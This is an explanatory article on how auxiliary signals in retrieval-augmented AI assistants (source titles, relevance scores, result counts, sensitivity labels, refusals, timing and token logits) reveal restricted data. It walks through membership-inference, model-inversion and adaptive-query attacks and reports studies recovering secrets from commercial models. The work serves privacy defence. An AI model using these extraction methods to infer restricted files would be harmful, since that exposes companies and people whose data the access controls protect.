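# How confidence scores, counts, titles and refusals in AI outputs reveal restricted information

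## What an AI response contains besides the answer

An AI system that answers questions from private documents usually returns source titles, relevance scores, result counts and sensitivity labels along with the answer text, and sometimes a refusal or an error message. An *output component* is any part of the output that someone can observe separately, and every component other than the answer text is an *auxiliary signal*. Auxiliary signals can reveal *restricted information*, meaning anything a given person has no permission to learn, whether a text, a fact in that text, or the fact that a record exists. An ordinary user can infer this information from ordinary output without breaking into the system.

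Such systems usually use *retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG), in which a system searches a document store and gives the passages it finds to a language model, which writes the answer. *SoK* (Bodea, Meisenbacher and colleagues, 2026), a review of 72 papers on privacy in RAG, explains that a language model on its own has no information from after its training data ends. Retrieval supplies this newer information, as well as a company's internal files, which are also missing from the training data.

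Suppose a company's assistant searches all staff files, including expense policies, meeting notes and one restricted file, the plan for a merger with a competitor named Aldermoor. The company's code name for the merger is Project Heron. Only five people may open the file. An *observer* is a person or program with a stated set of permissions that receives an output and draws conclusions from it. In this example, the observer is a sales employee who may not open the file.

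An *access control list* separates the five from everyone else. It belongs to a resource such as a file and names who may use that resource. It also sets out what each of them may do, such as read or edit, in the fuller of the definitions given by NIST, the US standards agency. Permissions can be very specific. In an example from *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), an officer may see claim 4471, because it is in her queue, but not claim 4472.

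### From question to response

The system builds an index before anyone asks a question. Software cuts each document into chunks, often a paragraph or two long, and an embedding model turns each chunk into a vector, a list of numbers. Passages with similar meanings get vectors that are close together. Microsoft builds an organisation-wide index from text files for its workplace assistant, Microsoft 365 Copilot, and shows users only the results they could already open. In a company with that set-up, the Heron plan and the canteen menu would be in the same index.

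When a user asks a question, the system has to check the user's permissions, and that check can produce a signal of its own in the form of a refusal or an access error. Microsoft says Copilot can access only the data that the signed-in user has permission to access. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* compares three ways of enforcing such a rule. A system can store access attributes with every chunk and filter at query time, keep the most sensitive documents in a separate store, or search everything and drop the forbidden chunks before the model reads them. The third method is the easiest to build but the weakest, because the store has already returned the forbidden chunks before they are dropped. The choice of method also affects auxiliary signals, since a search that runs over every file can leave traces of every file in its counts and scores.

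Microsoft sells developers an agentic retrieval service in which a language model splits a complicated question into smaller subqueries that run in parallel. For troubleshooting, the service can return an activity log with the text of each subquery, the number of hits, the filters in force and the time each step took. According to Microsoft's newer documentation, the service always returns the merged content, but the log and source references are optional. The developer who builds the assistant therefore largely decides whether a hit count reaches the sales employee.

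The ranking step orders the hits and gives each a relevance score. In a sample response on Microsoft's developer reference page *Retrieve grounding data*, a question about setting up the corporate VPN returns two extracts from one file, scored at about 0.84 and 0.75. According to Microsoft's documentation, the response format of an older product, now close to retirement, could include every document retrieved, each with its original search score. If a relevance threshold or the ranking had removed a document, the response could also include a code for the reason. A developer could therefore receive details of files that had contributed nothing to the answer.

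Generation adds the answer text, the citations and a set of numbers that most users never see. A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. For every possible next token, it computes a raw score called a *logit*. The software converts logits to probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing by the sum of the results. Suppose the model has written "The merger partner is" and only three tokens are possible, with logits of 4, 1 and 0. The first has a probability of e^4 / (e^4 + e^1 + e^0), or 93.6%, and the others have probabilities of 4.7% and 1.7%. Developers using OpenAI's API can request the logarithms of such probabilities along with the text. By default, OpenAI's file search tool returns the queries the model sent, the answer, and citations with file names, and developers can also request the underlying search results. In OpenAI's sample response,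 one answer has four citations, all to the same PDF.

Next, in many systems, a filter inspects the draft. The equivalent service from AWS, Amazon's cloud business, returns four fields: the answer, the citations, a session identifier, and a field that specifies whether a guardrail (a filter of this kind) intervened. OpenAI's format gives a refusal its own content type, separate from ordinary text, so a program can detect a refusal without analyzing its wording.

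Display, the last step, can add its own signal. Agents built with Microsoft's Copilot Studio show a shield icon with the highest sensitivity label among the sources behind the response, and a label beside each cited file, according to Microsoft's *View sensitivity labels in agent responses (preview)*. The labels are on by default for supported sources. In Copilot Cowork, a related product, the latest response shows the highest-priority label from any data the chat has used. These labels are meant to protect information, because a user who sees "Highly Confidential" knows to handle the text with care. But the shield describes the sources, and the answer beside it may contain nothing confidential.

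### One response, field by field

Suppose the sales employee asks the assistant whether the company will reorganise the sales team next year. A badly built system might return this record:

```
answer:          "I found no published plans for a reorganisation."
confidence:      0.58
results_found:   2
sources:
  - title:       "Sales handbook"
    link:        /files/hr/sales-handbook.docx
    relevance:   0.41
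    label:       General
    extract:     "The sales team has four regional groups."
  - title:       "Project Heron: merger integration plan"
    link:        /files/board/heron-integration.docx
    relevance:   0.93
    label:       Highly Confidential
    extract:     [withheld]
guardrail:       intervened
time_ms:         1840
```

The answer is harmless and the system has withheld the extract from the restricted file, but the employee still learns from the title that the company is planning a merger, and from the link that the plan belongs to the board. From the relevance score of 0.93, the employee can guess that the plan is closely related to reorganising the sales team. The guardrail field shows that the filter stepped in. Deleting the second source from the display would only partly help, because `results_found` would still be 2 with one source on the screen.

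This record is an invented worst case, though most of its fields have real counterparts. Microsoft's sample response contains a link, text extracts, relevance scores, a title, an author and a sensitivity label for each file. But Microsoft's service draws only on content that the calling user can open, so it would return no Heron entry if configured correctly. In the invented record, removing the Heron plan from the company's store would change nearly every field below the answer. Security researchers call the opposite property noninterference, meaning that changing restricted data changes nothing that an unauthorised observer can see.

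Vendors have noticed that details about a source can be as sensitive as its text. AWS's programming toolkit marks a cited source's text, location and metadata as sensitive, but not the field for guardrail intervention.

The last line of the record is the response time, which fits NIST's definition of a *side channel*. A side channel lets an attacker infer something about a secret from a program's non-functional characteristics, such as how long it runs or how much memory it uses, or from physical effects such as power consumption. Anyone with a clock can measure response time, even if no field reports it. Titles and relevance scores fit the definition less well because the system returns them on purpose, in documented fields.

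### Content, fact and existence

The Heron plan's content, any single fact in it, and its existence can each be secret. They often leak together, as in the record above, but any one can also leak alone.

A response can reveal restricted content. Suppose an employee asks how to move email accounts from one system to another, and the assistant replies with two sentences copied from the technical annex of the Heron plan, without a citation. The employee has now read restricted wording, but those sentences contain nothing about a merger, and nothing in the reply points to a restricted file.

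An assistant can reveal a fact without quoting the document that contains it. If it mentions that the company expects to merge with Aldermoor in March, the employee learns the main secret without seeing a sentence of the plan, and without knowing whether the remark came from a file, an email or the model's guesswork. *Protection Is Not One Event* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of this kind of leak in a RAG system running the small open model Qwen3-8B. With a guard against copied eight-token runs, copying of twenty-token passages fell to 0.0%, but an attacker who asked three questions, adapting each to the replies so far, still recovered 48.3% of the hidden facts. The test used only one model in a purpose-built testbed, so the figure can't be used to estimate how much auxiliary signals reveal in a company assistant. It is still good evidence that a system can reveal much of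 a document's content without reproducing any of its sentences.

NIST defines an *attribute inference attack* as one that works out sensitive attributes of a training record from partial knowledge of that record. The sales employee who already knows that Heron is a merger, and wants only the partner's name, is in much the same position, except that the information is in a document store instead of training data.

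A response can also reveal whether a record exists without revealing its contents (*existence disclosure*). Suppose the employee has heard a rumour about Project Heron and asks for the file. The assistant replies that the employee lacks permission to open it. When the employee asks about a made-up project, the assistant replies that it found nothing. The difference between the two replies confirms the rumour. This would hardly matter for a routine invoice, but for a merger, or a disciplinary file with a colleague's name in the title, the record's existence may be most of the secret.

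The systematic version of this is *membership inference*, which means working out from a system's outputs whether a given item is in a model's training data or, as Bodea and colleagues add for RAG, in the document store. Finding a document in the training data shows that a developer once used it, perhaps years ago, while finding it in a company's store shows that the company holds it now. The observer starts with a candidate document, such as a draft of the Heron plan, or a good description of it, and looks for behaviour that would be unlikely if the document were absent. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes some methods that compare the candidate with the generated text and others that rely on questions whose answers depend on the document's presence.

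Xu and colleagues define protected knowledge as stored content under a disclosure policy, and disclosure as releasing or reconstructing that content beyond what the policy allows. They list membership tests among the attacks on protected knowledge, although a test can succeed without recovering any content. A definition of restricted information that includes the existence of content covers these tests more directly.

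### Reciting secrets and stealing databases

Two better-known problems are related to this one. In the first, the model states the secret in its answer, either because it retrieved a restricted passage or because it memorised the text in training. Bodea and colleagues call this answer leakage. OWASP's *LLM02:2025 Sensitive Information Disclosure*, an entry in the software-security non-profit's list of security risks, also focuses on this problem, though it briefly warns about error messages and configuration details. A perfect filter on the answer text would solve this problem but would not change any other field of the Heron record.

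In the second, someone gets hold of the store itself. Access to the vectors alone can be enough, because a trained decoder can turn many of them back into readable text. Liu and colleagues cite a defence that encrypts the vectors while keeping them searchable. It cut the reconstructed text's score on BLEU, a 100-point measure of wording shared with the original, from 83 to 12. They point out that this protection does not stop the language model from quoting retrieved passages to a user. It also would not remove a title from a list of sources. The sales employee has no access to the vectors, only a normal account and whatever the assistant returns.

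Auxiliary signals such as scores, counts and titles don't fit neatly into existing classifications of leakage. Bodea and colleagues sort leakage by where it starts: the dataset, the vector database, the retrieved chunks, the answer, or the user's prompt. They have no separate category for auxiliary signals. They list source citation as a remedy for answer leakage, because a response is easier to flag when it can be traced to its origin. That may well be right for an auditor with full permissions, but the sales employee saw the words "Project Heron" in a citation.

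Liu and colleagues classified 118 papers on RAG defences by what each one measured. Only 21 mainly measured whether protected content reached a user or whether an attacker could rebuild it from the system. Another group of papers measures whether a system blocks forbidden documents, sometimes by how often it refuses forbidden questions. A refusal then counts as a success, even if its wording confirms that the forbidden document exists.

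## When a signal counts as revealing a secret

The Heron record fails the test of noninterference, which Goguen and Meseguer (1982) introduced in *Security Policies and Security Models* for computers with many users. One group of users does not interfere with another if nothing the first group does with a given set of commands affects what the second group can see.

The check for this compares any sequence of commands with the same sequence minus the first group's commands. The second group must see the same output after both. Rushby (1992), in *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies*, describes the check as an experiment in which an observer enters a command, looks at the result and tries to tell which of the two sequences came before it.

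Goguen and Meseguer give an example of existence disclosure. Suppose a file did not exist at the start, and the commands for creating, editing and deleting it do not interfere with a certain user. The system will then always report to that user that the file doesn't exist, whatever other people have done to it. Under this rule, a sales employee who asks for the Heron plan must get the same reply as if nobody had ever written it. Replying "You lack permission" breaks the rule, even though the employee still can't open the file.

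Access control lists only restrict who may open a file, so they don't define when a signal reveals a secret. Rushby objects that such rules describe a mechanism for enforcing security, so they give no guidance when the mechanism proves inadequate. Goguen and Meseguer instead put everything the system shows a user, including screens and listings, into a single output function. A title or a count therefore falls under the same rule as the answer text.

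### Noninterference for a system with random outputs

An AI assistant can give different replies to the same question, so a definition for AI has to compare probabilities. The secret is also usually in stored data and not in another user's commands. With those two changes, noninterference becomes:

> If two data stores agree on everything the observer is allowed to see, then for every sequence of questions the observer could ask, both stores must produce the same joint distribution of all output components.

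Let V(D) be the part of store D that the observer is allowed to see, and let O₁ to Oₖ be the output components. If two stores D and D′ satisfy V(D) = V(D′), then (O₁, …, Oₖ) must have the same joint distribution under both.

Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, give a computer-checked proof that every program in a small language for building AI agents satisfies a probabilistic form of noninterference. The guarantee doesn't cover what an observer might learn from whether a program finishes. In practice, evidence that a system violates noninterference has to come from comparing runs on different stores. *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations* (2026) similarly argues that a single run of a security benchmark can never show a violation, and that the evidence has to be statistical if identical runs can differ by chance.

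The distribution has to be joint because two fields that reveal nothing separately can reveal a secret together, and a reviewer who checks them one at a time would miss this. Suppose the assistant disguises its hit count by adding a random digit from 0 to 9 and showing only the last digit of the sum. The displayed digit is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 9, whatever the true count. Now suppose a troubleshooting field returns the random digit, which also reveals nothing about the count by itself. An employee who sees a disguised count of 7 and a random digit of 6 can subtract and learn that one file matched.

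### Leaving restricted text out of the computation

The most direct way to meet the standard is to compute the whole output from permitted data. Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models*, study models that answer from a personal archive of diary entries, messages and summaries. Their *admitted view* is the part of the archive that a policy lets through for a given question. They prove that if the output depends only on the policy, the question, the admitted view and random numbers, then two archives with the same admitted view produce the same distribution of outputs, however much their excluded content differs.

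This can be proved by giving both runs the same random numbers. Every input to the computation is then the same, so the output is too. For a system with memory, such as a chat assistant, the argument applies step by step, because the same starting state and inputs lead to the same next state.

The proof's assumptions can be hard to satisfy. The random numbers must be independent of the excluded content, and nothing else in the computation may depend on the archive. Alpay and Alpay give two examples of systems that fail in ways that checking the final prompt would miss. In one, the retriever lets excluded text influence which admitted records it selects. In the other, the neural encoder has already been trained on the excluded text.

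Dropping forbidden passages only after the search also breaks the theorem's assumptions. If the Heron plan takes one of ten places in the results, the model gets nine permitted passages instead of ten. This order of steps is common, and Liu and colleagues cite a test in which it exposed unauthorised context in 86.1% of base queries. The theorem doesn't cover response time or raw audit metadata, so a system could meet its assumptions and still leak information through either.

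Alpay and Alpay ran a small experiment to compare excluding a text with labelling it. They gave Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a very small open model, 32 invented cases with the answer options in both orders, for a total of 64 answers. They then added a summary that contradicted the original record. A single copy, labelled as an assistant's work, still changed 19 of the 64 answers. Removing the summary left no answers changed, which was certain in advance because the prompts were then identical to the originals. The added text was misleading, not secret, and results from such a small model are a poor guide to how well labels work on larger models.

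Much stronger models also let protected text affect their output. Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026), in *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, gave eight commercial models a secret number and told them never to reveal it. All eight refused every direct request. The researchers then asked for harmless, unrelated things and trained a separate program to guess the secret from the replies. The program did best against Claude Opus 4.6, recovering 82% of four-digit secrets exactly, compared with 0.01% by chance. For two of the eight models, it did no better than chance at that length. The attack also requires that the observer know the secret's length and that the model's instructions single out the value to protect. Still, the results are strong evidence that instructing a model to keep a secret in its prompt does not produce noninterference.

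### The membership game

Noninterference covers every possible difference in restricted data, while membership inference concerns a single document. *RAG Security and Privacy* (Arzanipour, Behnia and colleagues, 2025) defines membership inference as a game between an observer and a challenger who runs the RAG system.

1. The challenger flips a fair coin. On heads, the challenger picks a candidate document from the store, and on tails, one from outside it.
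2. The observer sends a question. The system retrieves passages and generates an answer.
3. The challenger gives the observer the question, the answer and the candidate document.
4. The observer guesses whether the candidate is in the store, and wins if the guess is right.

Blind guessing about whether a document is in the system is right half the time. The system has document-level membership privacy if, for any document, no computationally feasible strategy does better than that by more than a negligible amount. Arzanipour and colleagues sort observers by whether they can inspect the system's internals and whether they already know some of the data. A sales employee with a leaked draft of the Heron plan would be an "aware observer", who knows some of the data but can't inspect the internals.

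In this version the observer receives only the answer text. To cover auxiliary signals, the challenger must also give the observer the scores, counts, titles and everything else a real user would see. If documents in the store differ in subject or style from those outside it, the observer can win by reading the candidate document and ignoring the answer. Zhang (2026), in *From One Query to Many*, raises this problem with two published tests. A cleaner comparison uses one document and two stores that are identical except for that document.

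### How differential privacy limits the observer

*Differential privacy* is a limit on how much one document can affect the output of a random procedure. A procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two stores D and D′ that differ by one document, and any set S of outputs,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

If ε and δ are both zero, the document has no effect on the output distribution, as noninterference requires. Small values allow a small effect.

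An observer's *advantage* is the rate of saying "it's in the store" when that is true, minus the rate of saying so when it is false. Zhang shows that the advantage can't exceed (e^ε − 1 + 2δ) / (e^ε + 1). When δ is zero, the limit is 0.05 for ε = 0.1, 0.46 for ε = 1 and 0.9999 for ε = 10. With these limits, the observer can win the coin-flip game at most 52.5%, 73% and almost 100% of the time, respectively.

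Arzanipour and colleagues propose building this protection into the retriever by adding random noise to each document's relevance score before picking the top few. If the retriever's output is differentially private, nothing the language model computes from that output alone can weaken the guarantee, so the same limit applies to the answer. They give the limit on the advantage as δ alone, but it must also depend on ε, as in Zhang's formula.

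Noise on the scores is not enough if the retriever passes on real documents. When the Heron plan is not in the store, the chance of retrieving it is zero. Under the inequality, the chance of retrieving it when it is there can then be at most δ, however large ε is. Zhang makes this argument about sources shown to users, but it applies equally to passages given to a language model. Some designs therefore add the randomness during generation. In one that Zhang reviews, separate groups of retrieved documents each vote for the next token, so one document can change at most one vote. The system then releases a randomised version of the majority choice. The guarantee holds only if the retrieved documents stay internal, so listing source titles under the answer would break it.

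The guarantee also weakens with each answer because the ε values add up, so ten answers at ε = 1 have a combined guarantee of only ε = 10. This limits the worst case, and the attacks tried so far have fallen well short of it. In two tests at ε = 10 that Zhang compares, attacks scored between 0.45 and 0.53, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Without protection, they scored 0.61 to 0.66.

A guarantee that covers one document may not protect a company's secret when several documents mention it. If twenty files mention the merger, hiding one still leaves nineteen that reveal it. The general formula multiplies ε by the number of documents, so ε = 10 for one file becomes ε = 200 for all twenty.

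### Measuring a leak

Suppose the sales employee thinks there is a 10% chance that a merger file exists. A certain refusal appears 95% of the time if the file exists, and 2% of the time if it doesn't, because other things occasionally trigger it. In 1,000 situations like this, the file would exist in 100, and the refusal would appear in 95 of them. It would also appear in 18 of the other 900. So the file exists in 95 of the 113 situations with a refusal, or 84%. Bayes' rule does the same calculation with probabilities:

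(0.95 × 0.10) / (0.95 × 0.10 + 0.02 × 0.90) = 0.84.

One refusal has taken the employee from a vague suspicion to near confidence. Without the refusal, their estimate would have dropped to 0.6%. The strength of the signal is the ratio of the two rates, 95 to 2, or 47.5. Under noninterference, that ratio is 1 for every output that can occur, so no reply changes anyone's estimate.

Information theorists measure a leak as the observer's uncertainty before seeing the output minus the average uncertainty after seeing it, both in bits. A random two-digit number starts with log₂(100), or 6.64, bits of uncertainty. In the test by Fairoze and colleagues, the best attack on Gemini 3.1 Pro left 0.54 bits of uncertainty, so about 6.1 bits had leaked through harmless replies.

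A deterministic system always gives the same output for the same store and question, so all the uncertainty about its output comes from uncertainty about the store. The leak therefore equals the uncertainty of the output, as lecture slides from Aarhus University (2025) show. That uncertainty is greatest, at log₂(n) bits, when all n possible outputs are equally likely, so the system can leak at most log₂(n) bits per query on average. A random system has the same limit but usually leaks less, because some of the variation in its output is unrelated to the secret.

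A yes/no reply can leak at most one bit. If the response also includes one of ten counts and one of five labels, there are 100 possible responses and the maximum rises to about 6.6 bits. Twenty yes/no replies can distinguish about a million cases (2²⁰) if each question halves the remaining candidates. Ten would be enough to find the merger partner on a list of 1,000 companies. Kaneko and Baldwin (2025) tested seven language models in *Bits Leaked per Query* and found that the number of queries an adaptive attack needed was inversely proportional to the bits leaked per query.

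An average can hide a very revealing reply. In an example from *On Bounding Problems of Quantitative Information Flow* (2011), checking whether a secret is one particular value out of four equally likely ones leaks 0.81 bits on average. *On the Compositionality of Dynamic Leakage* (2019) measures the leak from each output separately. For a deterministic program, that leak is −log₂ of the output's probability, so "yes" leaks 2 bits and "no" only 0.4.

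Smith (2009), in *On the Foundations of Quantitative Information Flow*, argues that average bits have a more basic problem: they can be a poor guide to whether an observer will guess the secret in one try. Take a random 64-bit access key. A system that reveals the whole key one time in eight, and nothing otherwise, leaks 8 bits on average and gives an observer about a one in eight chance of guessing the key. A system that always reveals the last nine bits leaks 9, but the observer's chance is only one in 2⁵⁵, so most people would prefer the nine-bit leak for an access key.

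### Hard cases

An observer can learn a secret without any leak from restricted data. Suppose the employee asks about Aldermoor, and the assistant concludes from three newspaper articles that the two companies will probably merge. The reply would have been the same if nobody had written the Heron plan, so noninterference holds, but the employee has still learned the secret. Goguen and Meseguer deliberately set aside the inference of unauthorised information from authorised information, which they call aggregation. McLean's *Security Models and Information Flow* similarly distinguishes the flow of information from mere sharing. If the company wants to stop its assistant from speculating about mergers, tighter rules on the plan won't help, because the plan was not a source.

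A correct guess by the model is also not a leak. An assistant with no access to the plan might invent Aldermoor as the merger partner, and be just as likely to do so if the real partner were someone else. The employee then has the right name but no evidence for it. But if the employee guesses Aldermoor and the assistant confirms it from the plan, that is a leak. With 1,000 equally likely partners, the "yes" reveals about 10 bits, even though yes/no replies can't average more than one bit.

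A signal can mislead an observer. In the Bayes example, the system also refuses in 2% of cases where there is no file, and the employee's estimate that a file exists then jumps to 84% even though none does. The system still violates noninterference, because its behaviour depends on the restricted data, whether or not this observer ends up with a true belief. To judge what happened on one occasion, Clarkson, Myers and Schneider propose in *Belief in Information Flow* measuring the accuracy of an observer's beliefs instead of the uncertainty. Accuracy and uncertainty can rise together. When the file does exist, the refusal brings the employee's estimate much closer to the truth but raises the uncertainty from 0.47 to 0.63 bits, because 84% is closer to even odds than 10% is.

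How much a leaky signal reveals depends heavily on what the observer already knows. After the same refusal, an employee who had put the probability of the plan at 1% would raise it to 32%, while one who had overheard a board member and put it at 50% would raise it to 98%. Some fields, such as a file-name prefix that only the legal team uses for mergers, mean nothing without outside knowledge. A designer who approves fields because they look harmless is therefore guessing what observers know. Noninterference requires no such guess, because if the output distribution is the same with and without the plan, the output cannot change either employee's estimate.

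### Is noninterference too strict?

Strict noninterference forbids any trace of restricted data, but some useful outputs can't avoid one. A company may want search statistics drawn from all its files, or a manager may want to release a summary of a secret report. Security researchers have long allowed such exceptions. Rushby describes a policy that lets information pass from Top Secret down to Confidential only through a trusted "downgrader". *AgentSecBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, adapts noninterference by adding an explicit function for the leakage it allows.

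Strictness can also make an agent less useful. CaMeL is a system that tracks how information flows through an AI agent. According to Garby and colleagues, switching on its policy checks halves its usefulness on a set of banking tasks. Their own agent, with enforcement always on, did about as well as CaMeL without the checks. This is only one set of tasks, but it suggests that much of the loss comes from CaMeL's design rather than from strictness itself.

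Smith sees the appeal of measuring how much a system leaks, so that it can tolerate small leaks that are necessary in practice. The main danger is repetition. Each CaMeL run can reveal whether the security policy blocked the attempt, which is one bit. Garby and colleagues point out that the system runs inside an ordinary retry loop, so an attacker can repeat the run and collect a whole secret bit by bit. A quantitative standard must therefore limit the total leak over all queries. One design in Zhang's survey gives each document a privacy budget and stops using the document once the budget runs out.

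The size of the limit also matters. The refusal that took the employee from 10% to 84% would satisfy differential privacy with ε = 4, because its ratio of 47.5 is below the limit of e⁴, or about 55. Three of the five systems in Zhang's survey operate mainly around ε = 10, and Zhang found no justification for that value based on real deployments.

The strict standard seems better for protecting the existence of a restricted file wherever it is feasible, and it often is. An assistant can answer most of a sales employee's questions from files the employee may open, and can exclude other files from the computation from the start. A quantitative standard makes more sense for outputs that have to draw on restricted data, such as a company-wide statistic, as long as someone sets a total limit and works out what it means for the person or project the data describes.

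## Confidence scores and token probabilities

The Heron record includes the line `confidence: 0.58` with no explanation of what the number measures. Developers use "confidence" for at least four things. Each is computed differently, so each can reveal something about different restricted data.

One kind of confidence score is a classifier's *class probability*. A classifier is a model that sorts inputs into fixed classes, such as "spam" and "not spam". As *Defending Against Neural Network Model Inversion Attacks via Data Poisoning* (2024) describes, the classifier gives each class a number between 0 and 1, the numbers add up to 1, and the class with the highest number becomes the label. The numbers depend on the input and on what the classifier learned from its training data.

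A language model calculates *token probabilities* in much the same way, treating every token in its vocabulary as a class. These probabilities depend on the training data and on everything in the prompt, including retrieved passages that the user never sees. The model is likely to write a token that has a high probability, but the resulting sentence may still be false.

A model can also state its confidence in words, such as "I'm about 90% sure". It generates this phrase one token at a time, like the rest of the answer, and the 90% need not match any token probability.

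Lastly, a product can compute a score with whatever formula its developers choose. OpenAI's *Create a model response* describes a file search tool that gives each file a relevance score from 0 to 1. That score measures how well a file matches a search, so it can be high even when the answer is wrong. The 0.58 in the Heron record could be an average token probability, a number the model wrote, or a mix of search scores.

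### Why a score reveals more than a label

Suppose the sales employee asks a yes-or-no question: will the sales team get new managers next year? The assistant has put the Heron plan in the model's prompt, with an instruction to keep it secret, and the model answers "No". It would also have answered "No" without the plan, but including the plan raises the probability of "Yes" from 3% to 31%. The employee learns nothing from the answer alone, but if they also see the probability, and get 3% for the same question about other teams, they have reason to think that something is happening in sales.

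The most likely label is the one with the highest probability, so the full set of probabilities reveals at least as much as that label. A percentage rounded to a whole number has 101 possible values, so it can carry up to about 6.7 bits, compared with one bit for a yes/no label. Real scores usually carry less than the maximum, but they can show changes too small to flip the label.

### Reconstructing data from scores

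*Model inversion* means using a model's outputs to reconstruct data that it learned from or received. Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart (2015) based the attack on confidence values in *Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information and Basic Countermeasures*. They recovered recognisable images of a person's face using only the person's name and access to a facial recognition model.

The attacker searches for an image that the model confidently assigns to the named person by repeatedly changing an image to raise its confidence score. Scores make this search much easier because a slightly better image gets a slightly higher score. With only a label, the attacker would see no change until the image was already fairly good.

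The search produces a typical example of a class, which may not match any training photo. But in facial recognition, each class is one person, so a typical example resembles that person. *Membership Model Inversion Attacks for Deep Networks* (2019) reports that such attacks had worked mostly on simple models and usually produced unrecognisable images for deep neural networks.

Fredrikson and colleagues also estimated whether people who answered a lifestyle survey had admitted to cheating on their partners. *Are Your Sensitive Attributes Private?* (2022) describes a later attack of this kind. The attacker knows the rest of a person's record and its correct label, and enters the record into the model twice, once with "yes" for the secret answer and once with "no". If only one version gets the correct label, the attacker picks that version. Otherwise the attacker needs the confidence scores,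 and picks the version with the higher score if both labels are correct or the lower score if both are wrong.

Other researchers trained a second model that takes the first model's confidence scores for a particular input and tries to rebuild that input, as *Defending Model Inversion and Membership Inference Attacks via Prediction Purification* (2020) explains. The attack therefore threatens a photo that someone has just submitted, as well as the training data.

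### Membership inference from scores

Models often give higher confidence to examples they trained on than to new ones. In *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, Shokri and colleagues (2017) used such differences to work out whether a record was in a classifier's training data. They tested classifiers built with commercial services, including Google's.

The attacker can't see which records the target trained on, so they train *shadow models* that imitate the target, using records they know. A separate attack model then learns to distinguish the shadow models' scores for training records from their scores for other records. The attacker gives this attack model the target's scores for the record in question. According to *Defending Model Inversion and Membership Inference Attacks via Prediction Purification*, sorting the scores by size first could make the attack more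 accurate. This suggests the overall pattern of scores can reveal whether the target trained on a record, regardless of which classes the scores belong to.

Some attacks can work with labels alone, so hiding confidence scores may not stop them. In *Label-only Model Inversion Attack*, Ye and Zhu (2022) reconstructed "highly recognizable" records from a model that returned only labels. They used the model's error rate to estimate how far records typically lie from its decision boundary, where one label changes to another. They then generated substitute confidence scores from that distance and trained a reconstruction model on them.

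Membership inference is harder for large language models. *Pop Quiz Attack* (2026) attributes this to training sets being enormous and text inside them overlapping heavily with text outside. A news story outside the training set may share most of its sentences with stories in it.

Researchers still disagree about how to measure the success of membership inference. *Stop using Conventional Metrics to Evaluate Membership Inference Attacks on LLMs* (2026) calls for broader benchmarks, and *OLMo-Detect* (2026) introduces a benchmark that controls for confounders, such as differences in date or style. *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing* (2026) examines how far such tests can serve as evidence in copyright audits. For now, a high token probability is weak evidence that a particular document was in a large model's training data.

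### Testing whether a document is in the store

A document in a RAG store is easier to detect because the system can put it straight into the prompt. *DCMI* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2025) used the probability of the word "Yes" to test whether a document was in a store.

The observer, who already has the candidate text, asks the system whether the text is correct and records the probability of "Yes". A matching document in the store should raise that probability, but similar documents can too. So the observer asks again with a few words replaced by their opposites, and subtracts the second probability from the first. The difference is usually large if the store contains the exact document and small if it contains only similar ones.

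Gao and colleagues treat the system's probability as a weighted average over the retrieved documents. Suppose the exact document has a weight of 0.4 and gives "Yes" a probability of 0.95, while the others share a weight of 0.6 and give it 0.5. The total is 0.4 × 0.95 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.68. After the wording changes, the exact document gives "Yes" only 0.15, and the total drops to 0.36. For another candidate, which isn't in the store, several similar documents might give 0.70 both times. The first candidate's score drops by 0.32 and the second's by 0, which correctly identifies the first as the one in the store. A simple threshold on the original scores would pick the wrong candidate, because 0.70 is higher than 0.68.

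The researchers tested the attack on medical conversations and on research papers about COVID-19. Half the documents were in the store and half were not, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time. Across five RAG designs, the attack was right 74% of the time on the medical conversations and 73% on the papers. Its best reported result was 94%, against the older language model Flan-T5.

The researchers then removed the probabilities and the sample of known documents that the observer had used to tune the attack. The observer saw only "Yes" or "No", and counted a document as present if the answer changed from "Yes" to "No" after the change of words. Average accuracy fell by only about five percentage points, to 69% and 68%. Some of that drop probably came from losing the sample, since an observer who kept the probabilities but had no documents from the store typically lost one to three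 points. Without probabilities, the attack reached 62% accuracy on Dify and 74% on MaxKB, two platforms that companies use to build RAG systems.

These systems searched the whole store for every question, so the results don't apply to an assistant that searches only the files each user may open.

### What logits reveal about things nobody asked about

*What do your logits know?* (Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues, 2026), a study from Apple, found that token scores can contain facts unrelated to the question. The researchers used three open models that accept images and text: Qwen3-VL-8B, Llama-3.2-11B and LLaVA-7B. They showed each model a picture, asked whether it contained a certain object, such as a blue sphere, and requested a one-word reply. The pictures included everyday photographs and 2,400 computer-generated scenes, each with three to ten simple objects.

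The researchers recorded the highest logits for the first token of the reply. They then trained simple classifiers, called *probes*, to predict facts about the picture from those logits, and tested them on pictures not used in training. In one test, they imitated commercial interfaces that return only the top 20 scores for each token by keeping the top 20 logits and replacing the rest with the smallest of those 20.

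The table shows the probes' accuracy for Qwen3-VL-8B, averaged so that each possible answer counts equally. The first four rows concern the object in the question, and the last concerns photographs where the question was about something other than a person.

| Fact about the picture | Chance | "Yes" and "No" logits only | About 70 logits | Several hundred logits | Top 20 per reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
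| Object's colour | 12% | 14% | 85% | 85% | 48% |
| Object's shape | 33% | 37% | 98% | 100% | 64% |
| Object's material | 50% | 50% | 71% | 82% | 61% |
| Object's size | 50% | 56% | 81% | 87% | 67% |
| Whether a person is present | 50% | 50% | 73% | 92% | 58% |

The two logits for "Yes" and "No" revealed almost nothing about the objects, but they contained some information about how blurred or noisy the picture was. Most of the leaked information came from the logits of tokens the model had almost no chance of writing. About 70 of these final logits held roughly as much information as the same number of readings from inside the model's layers, which an ordinary user can't obtain.

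The figures for shape and colour overstate the leak, because every question named the shape and many named the colour, so the person asking already knew them. But the probes also did well on properties the question left out, such as the size of an object identified only by its colour and shape.

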